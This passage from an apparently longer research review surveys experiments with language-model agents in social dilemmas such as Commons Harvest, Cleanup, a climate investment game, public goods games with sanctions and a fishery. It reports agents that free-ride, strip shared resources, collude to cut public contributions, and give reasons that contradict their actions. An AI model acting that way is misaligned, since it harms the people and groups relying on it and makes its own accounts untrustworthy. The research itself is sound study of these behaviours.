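In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put agents run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot version of the apple game. They wrote a program that describes each visible object in a sentence with its coordinates, because the models had trouble working out where things were from a grid of symbols. An agent might read that an apple two squares away belongs to tree 6, or that another player, Laura, has just taken one. The model receives the ten nearest observations and a description of how apples regrow.

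GPT-3.5 handled most of the agent's planning and reflection, and GPT-4 chose among four actions: go to a position, explore, stay put, or immobilise a named player with a beam. Ordinary code then worked out the individual steps for carrying out the action. A player hit by the beam left the game for five steps.

With these actions, the agents don't have to learn how to move and aim, which took the 2017 learners hundreds of episodes. The text also gives the players' names and shows who took which apple, and the agents have a memory, so unlike the 2017 learners they could punish someone for past conduct. The payoffs are unchanged, and whoever eats an apple still earns one point.

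Mosquera and colleagues ran each scenario ten times. With three agents and six trees, a run took two to three and a half hours on average and cost about 7 to 16 dollars, so running thousands of episodes, as in reinforcement learning, was impractical.

### Cooperators who would not attack

Groups with no assigned personality earned the most per agent. Groups told to be selfish came next, and groups told to be cooperative earned the least, even when the prompt explained what cooperation meant in this game.

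Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the beam. The cooperative agents attacked least, apparently because the models equated cooperation with not attacking, even where an attack might have been the only way to stop an over-harvester. This fits language models' preference in public goods games for rewarding others over punishing them. These runs had no bots, so the over-harvesters that the cooperative agents spared were one another. The cooperative agents were also no more careful with the trees. They moved towards the nearest apple about as often as agents with other personalities did when it was the last one on its tree.

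The result resembles the recovery in the 2017 apple field, and the mechanism may be the same, since an immobilised agent cannot eat. But Perolat and colleagues tested that mechanism by disabling the beam, while Mosquera and colleagues compared groups with different prompts, which may therefore have differed in other ways too. Their selfish agents also attacked less and explored more when the prompt defined selfishness, a difference that remains unexplained.

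Wording may also have influenced the language agents. The description of the world does not mention attacks, so an agent would have learned about them mainly from its list of valid actions, where the attack is called "immobilize player". Unlike a reinforcement learner, which knows the attack only by its effects, a language agent also understands the name, and an agent told to be cooperative has a reason to avoid anything that sounds hostile.

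### One tree, and two trained bots

Mosquera and colleagues made the game harder by giving three agents a single tree in a confined space, where they could all see it constantly. No group harvested it sustainably. Cooperative agents ate more slowly and kept the tree alive slightly longer than the others, but they did not earn much more. The agents had also read the regrowth rule, so they probably did not fail for lack of information about the rule or the stock. However, they could not talk to one another, and an agent that spared the last apple could not be sure the others would too.

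In another scenario, two language agents played alongside two reinforcement-learning bots from the Melting Pot suite. The bots earned more on average, mostly because they took every apple in sight while the language agents spent more time exploring. Their rewards also levelled off sooner. In half the runs, at least one language agent earned more than a bot. The bots attacked almost five times as often, sometimes without a clear target, but the language agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit.

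The paper contradicts itself on which side destroyed more trees. The body text says that the language agents depleted trees more often than the bots, but the caption of the figure it describes says they did so less often. The caption is probably right, because the next sentence in the body text says the language agents showed some restraint, and the discussion says that the bots consistently harvested unsustainably and that the agents should have attacked them to protect the trees.

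Even on that reading, the contest is weak evidence about reinforcement learners in general. Melting Pot's designers supplied these bots as greedy opponents with fixed policies. Learners trained in other ways have guarded bushes or left apples to regrow in much the same game.

### A player named as selfish

In another scenario, Mosquera and colleagues prompted one of the three agents, Pedro, to be selfish, and told all three at the start that he was entirely selfish and a threat to the trees. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him. Each had two possible targets, so choosing at random would have sent about 50% of their attacks at Pedro.

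This looks more like a sanction than the tagging of 2017 did, because the agents singled out a player for his reputed conduct. But they learned of that conduct from the experimenters, and might have attacked Pedro just as often if he had harvested carefully. Telling the agents that a careful player was the selfish one would show whether they were responding to what he did or to what they had been told. Mosquera and colleagues say the attacks helped sustain the field, but their evidence is the number of attacks, which doesn't show that the apples lasted longer.

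### Small models with and without ready-made moves

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, show how much depends on the moves an agent can choose from. Seven copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, played Melting Pot's Cleanup by choosing basic moves such as turning, stepping and firing. In 5,250 decisions, the untrained model fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time, otherwise stood still, and never turned. In one case it faced west and fired into empty sand while the dirt lay to the north. The group ate no apples, although the model would look extremely cooperative if judged only by its choices.

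Mao and Perrault then gave the agents a menu of actions such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple" at a given position. Code hid the options that couldn't work at that moment and carried out the one the agent chose. Mao and Perrault also trained the agents with reinforcement learning, usually giving each agent its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. The table gives the average number of apples the whole group ate per episode.

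| Agents | Cleanup | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, basic moves | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, basic moves | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 76.6 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 90.4 |
| Trained, menu, separate adapters | 93.3 | 95.7 |

These figures come from one training run per method, but the full method also worked with four small models trained five times each. In Commons Harvest, most of the improvement came from the menu. Training on basic moves failed because the agents almost never earned an apple by chance, so there was nothing to reinforce. In Cleanup, the menu was not enough, and neither was training with a shared adapter, which made all seven agents behave alike. With separate adapters, they divided the work. Three mostly ate, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one barely moved.

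The number of apples eaten was a poor measure of conservation. In a separate test of Commons Harvest, the untrained agents with the menu stripped all six patches by about step 200 of 400. The trained agents kept about 2.5 patches alive to the end, with roughly two agents harvesting while the rest waited. The group's total rose 28%, from 76.7 to 98.3 apples.

The untrained groups emptied their field about halfway through the episode, as the 2017 learners did at their worst point. No one had rewarded these copies for harvesting, so greed learned from the game cannot explain the collapse. The later restraint does not show that self-interested language agents can learn to conserve, because Mao and Perrault trained every agent on the group's total reward. An agent that cleaned got full credit for apples that others ate. This removes the conflict between individual and group, leaving a coordination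 problem. The menu also uses information from outside an agent's own view, which makes coordination easier.

### Current models learning to free-ride

Guo and colleagues kept the conflict of interest. In the prompts, they tell each agent that only the apples it eats itself count towards its score and that cleaning helps everyone. The agents cannot talk to each other. Five copies of one model play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each agent carries its own notes and a record of its experience from one trial to the next. The eight models tested include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, both from September 2026 or shortly before.

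In the Cleanup version, almost every model did better in the second trial than in the first. After that, many teams declined as fewer agents cleaned. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners,

1/(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_5²)

where s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. It equals 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was probably just slower to learn how to clean.

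A falling number could reflect an efficient division of labour instead of free-riding, so Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning, and their returns stayed high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

One GPT-6 Sol agent cleared no waste in the first two trials and ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. In its notes for the third trial, it recorded which teammates cleaned which kind of waste and concluded, "Let them clean while I harvest." By step 116 it could see no apples, and all four teammates were in the orchard.

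Difficulty may have been part of the reason, along with selfishness. In this version, an agent has to combine two tools in the right order before it can clean anything. Only 7 of the 16 possible pairs work, and the agents don't know which. The same GPT-6 Sol agent had tried several pairs in the first trial without clearing any waste. Agents give up more eating time to contribute here than in the original Cleanup because they first have to find a working pair, and an agent that never finds one can't contribute.

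Every team exhausted the orchard in the Harvest version, although the prompt includes a warning that a patch eaten bare produces nothing more for the rest of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made it last much longer than the others did, but their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, the agents concluded in nearly all of their notes that restraint was not worthwhile because others took the apples. One agent wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." The same reasoning makes the last apple in a patch a dilemma for reinforcement learners. The notes may not have caused the agents' behaviour, but they changed at about the time the orchards began to die sooner.

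Guo and colleagues did not train reinforcement learners in these games, so the comparison is with a scripted program that eats apples as fast as it can. All eight models outscored the script in the Harvest version, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so clearly. GPT-6 Sol's teams still stripped the orchard early. Apples are worth more at some stages of ripeness than at others, so an agent can presumably beat the script by picking apples at the right stage, without conserving any. The agents also had a beam much like the one behind the 2017 recovery, but they had only five trials to find a use for it, far fewer than the 2017 learners needed.

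### One program for every player

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing each move itself. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for Cleanup and for Gathering, a game in which apples return every 25 steps and players are tempted to attack rivals. All ten players ran the same program, which the model revised three times based on the results. In one condition the model received only the average reward, and in the other it also received the four group measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed, including equality and sustainability. The table gives the group's reward per step.

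| Method | Gathering | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with group measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Gemini, reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Claude, with group measures | 3.53 | 1.37 |
| Claude, reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 |
| Program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcement learner | 0.77 | −0.16 |

Gallego suggests that the group measures helped in Cleanup because the average reward is low both when too few agents clean and when too many do. A low sustainability score indicates too little cleaning, and a low equality score indicates too much. With this information, the models wrote programs that sent more players to clean as pollution rose.

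The gap between the programs and the reinforcement learner is less informative than it looks. The learner was a simple tabular method, storing a separate value for each situation it distinguished. It did worse than a program that just walks to the nearest apple. The written programs could also read the full state of the game, including everything outside a player's view.

More importantly, no player in these groups could defect on its own. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on the same approach, points out that cooperation becomes joint optimisation when one program controls every agent. The program can make some players clean even when this lowers their own reward, so cooperation does not depend on being rational for each agent. These scores therefore show how well a model can design a cooperative group, not whether its agents would cooperate if each had its own interests.

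### Companies, investors and a warming climate

The most direct comparison uses InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend part of their capital on reducing climate risk. Each company pays for its own mitigation, but every company benefits from fewer disasters. Mitigation also raises a company's public ESG score, a rating of its environmental and social record that investors may consider. *InvestESG* (2024) found that when investors care only about financial returns, a company always earns more by not mitigating, although average profits are higher when more companies mitigate.

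*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) replaces the original 100 yearly steps with ten decade-long steps and compares four kinds of decision-maker. The reinforcement learners were three companies and five investors, each trained on its own reward for 80,000 episodes, with three random seeds. A central planner, also a reinforcement learner, controlled all the companies' capital and maximised their combined profit, with no investors in the game. The language agents ran on GPT-4.1 or on o4-mini, a reasoning model. In the fourth group, people played the companies.

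The language agents spent far more on mitigation than the profit-driven learners, and climate risk ended up much lower. They even spent more than the planner. If the planner's policy is close to optimal, this extra spending lowered the group's profit, although each company was prompted to maximise its own long-term capital growth.

Poor arithmetic was one possible reason, so the researchers added a table of immediate costs and benefits to the prompt. In their sample table, a company that spends 10% of its capital pays 1.67 trillion dollars and prevents losses of 0.093 trillion in that period. With the table, both models spent less, but still more than the planner. However, the sample table shows a loss for all six options and omits the benefits in later decades, so the agents may have cut spending simply because the table made it look unprofitable, much as GovSim agents may have followed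 the limit in the universalization line.

Mitigation spending also depended on the prompt's wording. In the original prompt, each agent is a "Chief Sustainability Officer" who must reflect on balancing short-term profits with long-term sustainability. When the researchers removed the climate language and called mitigation "Option 1", spending fell but stayed above the planner's level. They suggest that the models recognised a social dilemma even in neutral terms. But under the neutral prompt, the agent has to give a percentage for Option 1 and enter zero for everything else, so a model that tends to answer with a moderate number would also appear cooperative. Testing a version in which Option 1 benefits nobody would help to separate these explanations.

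The human players also spent more than the profit-driven learners, and the study concludes that language agents behave more like people than reinforcement learners do. The evidence is very weak, because only three people played, in a single game. The investors in that game copied language-model investors from an earlier run. The company with the highest ESG score received whatever the highest-scoring company had received in that run, so the players could have mitigated to attract money as well as to contribute to the group.

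A company's spending on mitigation is an imperfect measure of cooperation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that, with investors' portfolios held fixed, InvestESG is a social dilemma only when the setting for how strongly mitigation reduces climate risk is within a certain range. Above that range, even selfish companies mitigate. In the same study, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the method that produced bush-guarding agents in the apple field, reached the same final climate risk as ordinary PPO agents while spending much less on mitigation.

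### When talking lowers contributions

In GovSim, groups that could talk overfished less often. But in the climate game, language-model companies that could negotiate spent much less on mitigation than those that could not. More than half of what they said was aimed at building alliances, and some proposed that nobody mitigate at all in the first round.

The study's explanation is that the companies treated mitigation as an expense needed to attract investors. Each had to keep up with the others' ESG scores, so by agreeing to keep their scores low, they could all save money without losing investment to a rival. Talk may therefore have had a similar effect in both games by helping the agents agree on a common limit. This limit protected the stock in the fishery by restricting catches, but in the climate game it restricted contributions to the public good.

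The study describes this result inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the companies gained as a group. According to the main text, talking brought spending closer to the planner's level, which would mean the companies corrected their overspending. But according to the figure's caption, results moved towards those of the profit-driven learners, which would mean the companies began to free-ride together.

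In a separate experiment, the researchers gave ten language-model investors motives based on a survey of real investors, about half of whom saw no reason to consider ESG scores. The companies responded by spending less on mitigation, and those run by GPT-4.1 spent even less than the reinforcement learners.

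## Free-riding and sanctions in a public goods game for language models

Companies in the climate game could not directly penalise one another for contributing too little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language agents that power in a public goods game. In each round, an agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much to contribute. Conventional language models mostly joined the sanctioning group and contributed well, much as people had in the same game. Reasoning models contributed less, and some free-rode heavily. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people had done the opposite.

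### People choosing between two groups

The game comes from an experiment that the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, and which Gürerk (2007) describes in detail in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. Eighty-four people played 30 rounds in populations of twelve. Each round, they chose a group and played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice, contributing up to 20 tokens to a pool that was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group then saw one another's contributions and could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

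In the first round, 37% of people chose the sanctioning group. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because they punished heavily. Contributions then collapsed in the sanction-free group. From the fifth round, a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free-rider outside it, and people switched groups. By the last round, 93% were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while those outside contributed nothing.

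About 13% of the participants started this process by both contributing highly and punishing others in the first round, although they would have earned more by leaving the punishing to someone else. Among newcomers to the sanctioning group, 63% also began to punish as soon as they arrived. Second-order free-riding became less tempting as free-riders disappeared and there was less to punish. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned only about 1% less than those who did not.

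In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five met all the criteria for a successful replication. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were in the same direction but weaker, and in Oxford only 64% of people ended in the sanctioning group. More than half of the participants in every laboratory chose the sanctioning group in the first round, so the early reluctance did not reappear. The eventual move towards sanctions is therefore a much more reliable benchmark for language agents than the initial aversion to them.

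### The version for language agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the human experiment's multiplier, endowments and sanction costs, but used seven copies of one model and 15 rounds. As in the human experiment, players could not talk, and their identities were reshuffled every round. An agent could therefore punish a low contribution, but could not recognise the same agent later to repay a favour or take revenge.

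If everyone joins the same group, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, compared with 0.13 for a person in the original groups of twelve. The return depends on how many others choose the same group. In one round, an o1-preview agent calculated that if it were alone in its group, its 20 tokens would become 32, so contributing would be profitable. This could not happen in the human experiment, where a lone member had no decision to make.

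Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the second endowment of 20 tokens, meant for sanctions, as going to members of the sanctioning group. If only they received it, joining that group would bring an extra 20 tokens a round, and the choice would be weak evidence of an agent's attitude to sanctions. The payoffs indicate that both groups received it. A sample of the data shown to agents lists 20 tokens from the second stage for a member of the sanction-free group, and an o1-preview agent noted that free-riders there earned 40 tokens a round. Lo Iacono and colleagues confirm that both groups received the second endowment in the human experiment.

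### Who contributed and who free-rode

In the table, "free-riding" is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed five tokens or fewer. The first four models are conventional, and the rest are reasoning models.

| Model | Runs | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
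| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
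| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one, but the stronger claim in the paper's title, that reasoning models become free-riders, holds unevenly. Only o1-mini free-rode heavily across several runs. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, because the runs were expensive, and o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if the title's claim were generally true, though one run at high effort is weak evidence for a trend.

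All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, and the experiment did not compare any of them with the same model answering without reasoning. Other differences in training could therefore explain part of the gap.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare Llama's 18.7 tokens with an average of 18.3 for people. The human figure covers only members of the sanctioning group. This matters little for Llama, because nearly all its agents joined that group, but it is a high standard for models whose agents split between the two groups. In the first round, people across both groups contributed only about 9 tokens on average.

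High contributions did not always make agents richer. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so if nobody punishes, agents that contribute c tokens each should earn an average of

40 + 0.6c

Each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Under the payoff rules, Llama's agents could have earned 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but they earned 46.8. GPT-4o's agents contributed less than Llama's but earned more, because they lost almost nothing to punishment. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's agents earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all free-ridden and nobody had punished. If the payoffs followed the stated rules, each o3-mini agent spent about 2.6 tokens a round on punishment.

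### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models by how their contributions changed. The four conventional models contributed more over time. A typical Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth. o3-mini's contributions barely changed at low and medium reasoning effort. One o3-mini agent contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, although all seven agents would have earned more if they had all contributed everything. It first described this as a balance between its own benefit and the group's, and in later rounds it noted that the others were contributing the same amount.

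Cooperation among o1-mini agents declined. One agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round to encourage contributions, and contributed 10 tokens. The others punished it so heavily that its payoff was negative. This drove it to the sanction-free group, where it contributed nothing and was still free-riding in the tenth round.

Some people in the original experiment also preferred to free-ride where nobody could punish them, but most came back once the sanctioning group paid better. Their return depended on a minority who kept contributing and punishing while it was unprofitable. Seven copies of the same model may include no such minority. If all of them respond to punishment by leaving, none remain to make the sanctioning group attractive. Mixing o1-mini with a few Llama agents would test this explanation.

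Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the last pattern, seen in o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, "unstable". An o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in the fourth round for a safe 40 tokens, then returned later and earned 66 in a single round, largely from rewards. But these two models had only one run each, while the results for the others are averages of five. Averaging smooths out swings that happen at different times, which may be part of why the other models look steadier.

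### Rewards instead of punishments

People in the original experiment assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, while the models assigned between 0 and 0.88. One possible reason is that the conventional models had no free-riders to punish. This cannot be the whole explanation, because o1-mini's groups had many free-riders and still gave more rewards than punishments. Among people, the ratio also stayed fairly stable as free-riding disappeared.

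In the human experiment, contributions seem to have risen because of punishment rather than rewards. Each punishment token a person received went with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in their next contribution, while rewards had a slightly negative effect that could have been due to chance. Gürerk also ran versions in which the sanctioning group could use only one of the two. With punishment alone, people cooperated as well as they did with both. With rewards alone, contributions began fairly high and then decayed. He points out that rewards go mainly to people who are already contributing and someone has to keep paying for them, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone complies.

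The conventional models therefore maintained high contributions with rewards, which had failed to maintain them among people. They may respond to rewards better than people do, or sanctions may have made little difference to them. GPT-4o-mini's agents chose the sanction-free group in about 41% of their decisions and still always contributed more than five tokens. Llama agents sometimes rewarded everyone equally, which gives no one a reason to contribute more than the rest. Running the same models with no sanctions at all would show how much the rewards affected contributions.

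The preference for rewards resembles the behavior of the apple-field agents that rarely attacked when told to be cooperative. But GPT-4o, at least, will evidently punish in some situations. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) cast it as an onlooker after one player had taken points from another. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker or do nothing, and it punished in 98 of 100 trials. When a partner had failed to return GPT-4o's own generosity, the model punished in only 13. These games gave it no option to reward, however, and punishment cost less than in the public goods game.

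### The reasons agents gave

To find out why the patterns differed, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' written justifications into 15 types. A justification could belong to more than one type. The table compares contribution decisions by the increasingly cooperative agents with those by the increasingly defecting ones.

| Reason given | Cooperative agents | Defecting agents |
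|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Maximising payoff | 84.5% | 50.7% |
| Acting on a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing alone | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast the cooperative agents' social motives with the defectors' self-interest, but the cooperative agents cited their own payoffs more often. A Llama agent justified contributing all 20 tokens by saying this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong before any rewards or punishments, because a contributor in a group of seven loses about 0.77 of every token contributed. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from overlooking the conflict between the agent's interest and the group's. A model that does the arithmetic more carefully would notice the conflict and might free-ride.

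The agents' justifications can't settle this, because they don't always match what the agents did. In the final round, an o1-preview agent argued for contributing 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

### Different rules and different wording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the contrast between Llama and o1-mini held when they changed the multiplier, the punishment rules, the endowment and the wording. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment in every version, and o1-mini between 7% and 50% in the versions with altered rules, so the gap did not depend on one set of parameters. But they ran each new version only once and did not test o3-mini or o1-preview, for which the evidence was least clear.

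Some of the changes affected o1-mini considerably. Its average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though a higher multiplier increases the return on contributing. With an endowment of 10 tokens, o1-mini contributed about half. The study still counted contributions of five tokens or fewer as free-riding in that version, so it classified an agent that gave exactly half its endowment as a free-rider.

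Another version presented the game as a community project with an "Independent Group" and an "Accountable Group", the latter being the one with sanctions. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46% of decisions. The prompt also told agents that they would receive the second 20 tokens if they joined the Accountable Group, without mentioning that the other group received them too. o1-mini still chose the Accountable Group about as often as before, in 29% of decisions.

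### The same models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado offer a closer test of reasoning, because they compared conventional and reasoning models from the same developer. In their public goods game, each model in a group of four either contributed 100 points or kept them all, and the game doubled the group's total contributions. The game had one round and no punishment. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

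| Conventional model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in all four model families, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude still contributed almost every time with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning, although it never free-rode in the repeated game with sanctions. How often a model cooperates in one version of a public goods game is evidently a poor predictor of how it will behave in another.

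Li and Shirado also changed how much GPT-4o reasoned. When they made it write out 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%. These tests are better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of two models, because the model stays the same. But GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step included ensuring self-interest. The original instructions never told the model to maximise its points, so the steps may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

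When GPT-4o and o1 played together for ten rounds, GPT-4o came to cooperate less and o1 more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50% because GPT-4o's decrease was larger than o1's increase. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o's decline looks like the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and Gächter found in people.

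Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their conventional counterparts in all three punishment games, whereas those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in one game and more in the other two. In the sanctioning experiment, three of the five reasoning set-ups had the highest ratios of punishment to reward.

### When free-riding also breaks a promise

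In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of two-player games with moral stakes. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully, so contributing less means lying to a partner. In the others, free-riding harms users' privacy or the environment. Most opponents either always cooperated or always defected. The scores below combine the share of the endowment contributed in a public goods game with the share of cooperative choices in a prisoner's dilemma.

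| Model | Neutral wording | Moral setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Two reasoning models had the lowest scores, but o3-mini scored higher than two conventional models and almost matched Llama. With neutral wording, GPT-4o, Llama and o3-mini had almost the same scores. Llama had contributed 94% of its endowment in the game with sanctions, so its cooperation there probably depended on the other agents, the chance to sanction or some other feature of that game. A moral setting raised every model's score, while simple paraphrasing changed the scores of the two models tested by only about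 2 percentage points on average.

Conventional models can also stop contributing over time. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0 played ten rounds of a public goods game. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and declined, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

### Newer reasoning models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The finding about developers fits Li and Shirado's result that Claude kept contributing when it reasoned. It also fits Guo and colleagues'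 river game, in which Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept cleaning while GPT-6 Sol teams increasingly left the work to others.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for the individual as well as the group. The reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, cooperated every time, while conventional models did not. There was only one run per model in each condition, but the result suggests that conventional models sometimes get the payoffs wrong, as Llama did in its justification.

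Better calculation could then make models more cooperative in some games and less cooperative in others. In the GovSim fishery, where reasoning models generally do better, a model that calculates well can see that large catches will soon empty the lake. The same skill shows it that keeping the tokens always earns more in a one-round public goods game. How a model acts on that knowledge depends on what its developer trained it to value, which may be why reasoning changed Gemini's choices almost completely and Claude's hardly at all.

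## Language agents that learn from results: imitation, selection and reward training

Learning from rewards drove both the collapse and the recovery in the apple field. But most of the language-agent simulations described so far had no mechanism that made highly rewarded behaviour more common.

Several studies have restored that pressure. Some let agents imitate neighbours with high payoffs or pass the strategies of the most successful agents to new ones, while others train a model's weights on rewards from the game. Learning from individual payoffs usually made the agents greedier, as it had with the reinforcement learners. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more generous over the generations in three of five runs.

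### A fishery with fines and votes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, put ten villagers beside a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each villager has to eat a fixed amount of fish per round. Any surplus adds to its wealth, and a villager whose wealth drops below zero starves. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort multiplied by the stock, so the same effort catches less as the lake empties.
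2. Each agent may name one villager to punish, which reduces that villager's wealth.
3. Each agent revises its personal strategy, a short statement of how it should fish, and proposes a rule for the village.
4. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning rule goes word for word into everyone's prompts for the next round.

If R fish remain after the harvest, the next round starts with

R + rR(1 − R/300)

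fish, where r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when 150 fish remain. The lake then produces 45 new fish per round in the "rich" setting (r = 0.6) but only 15 in the "harsh" one (r = 0.2), or 4.5 and 1.5 per villager.

The prompts contain neither this formula nor the one that turns effort into fish. Agents have to work out the consequences from the efforts and payoffs they see, whereas GovSim agents could read how the fish regrow. Gupta and colleagues left the formulas out because a model that knows the payoffs might recall a cooperative strategy from its training data. The prompts do include other details, such as the fact that villagers can starve and how much a punishment takes away. Each agent also starts with either an altruistic strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Take as much as you can before others do".

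Gupta and colleagues first tested the game on simple rule-following agents, which imitate by copying. Agent i meets a random agent k and adopts its strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i)))

where P is an agent's recent payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. If both earn the same, the chance is 50%, and it rises as k earns more. Language agents copy nothing automatically. They see what other villagers did and earned, and may or may not take this into account when they rewrite their own strategies. This is a much weaker form of learning than in the apple field, because a high payoff changes behaviour only if the model decides to follow it.

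### Seven models on the lake

The study compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and at most 50 rounds per run. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any villager starved. A short survival time can therefore result from overfishing or from one villager catching too little.

On the harsh lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started with altruistic strategies. The smaller models collapsed early with either kind of strategy. However, Gupta and colleagues report only one significant difference between individual models in this setting, between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

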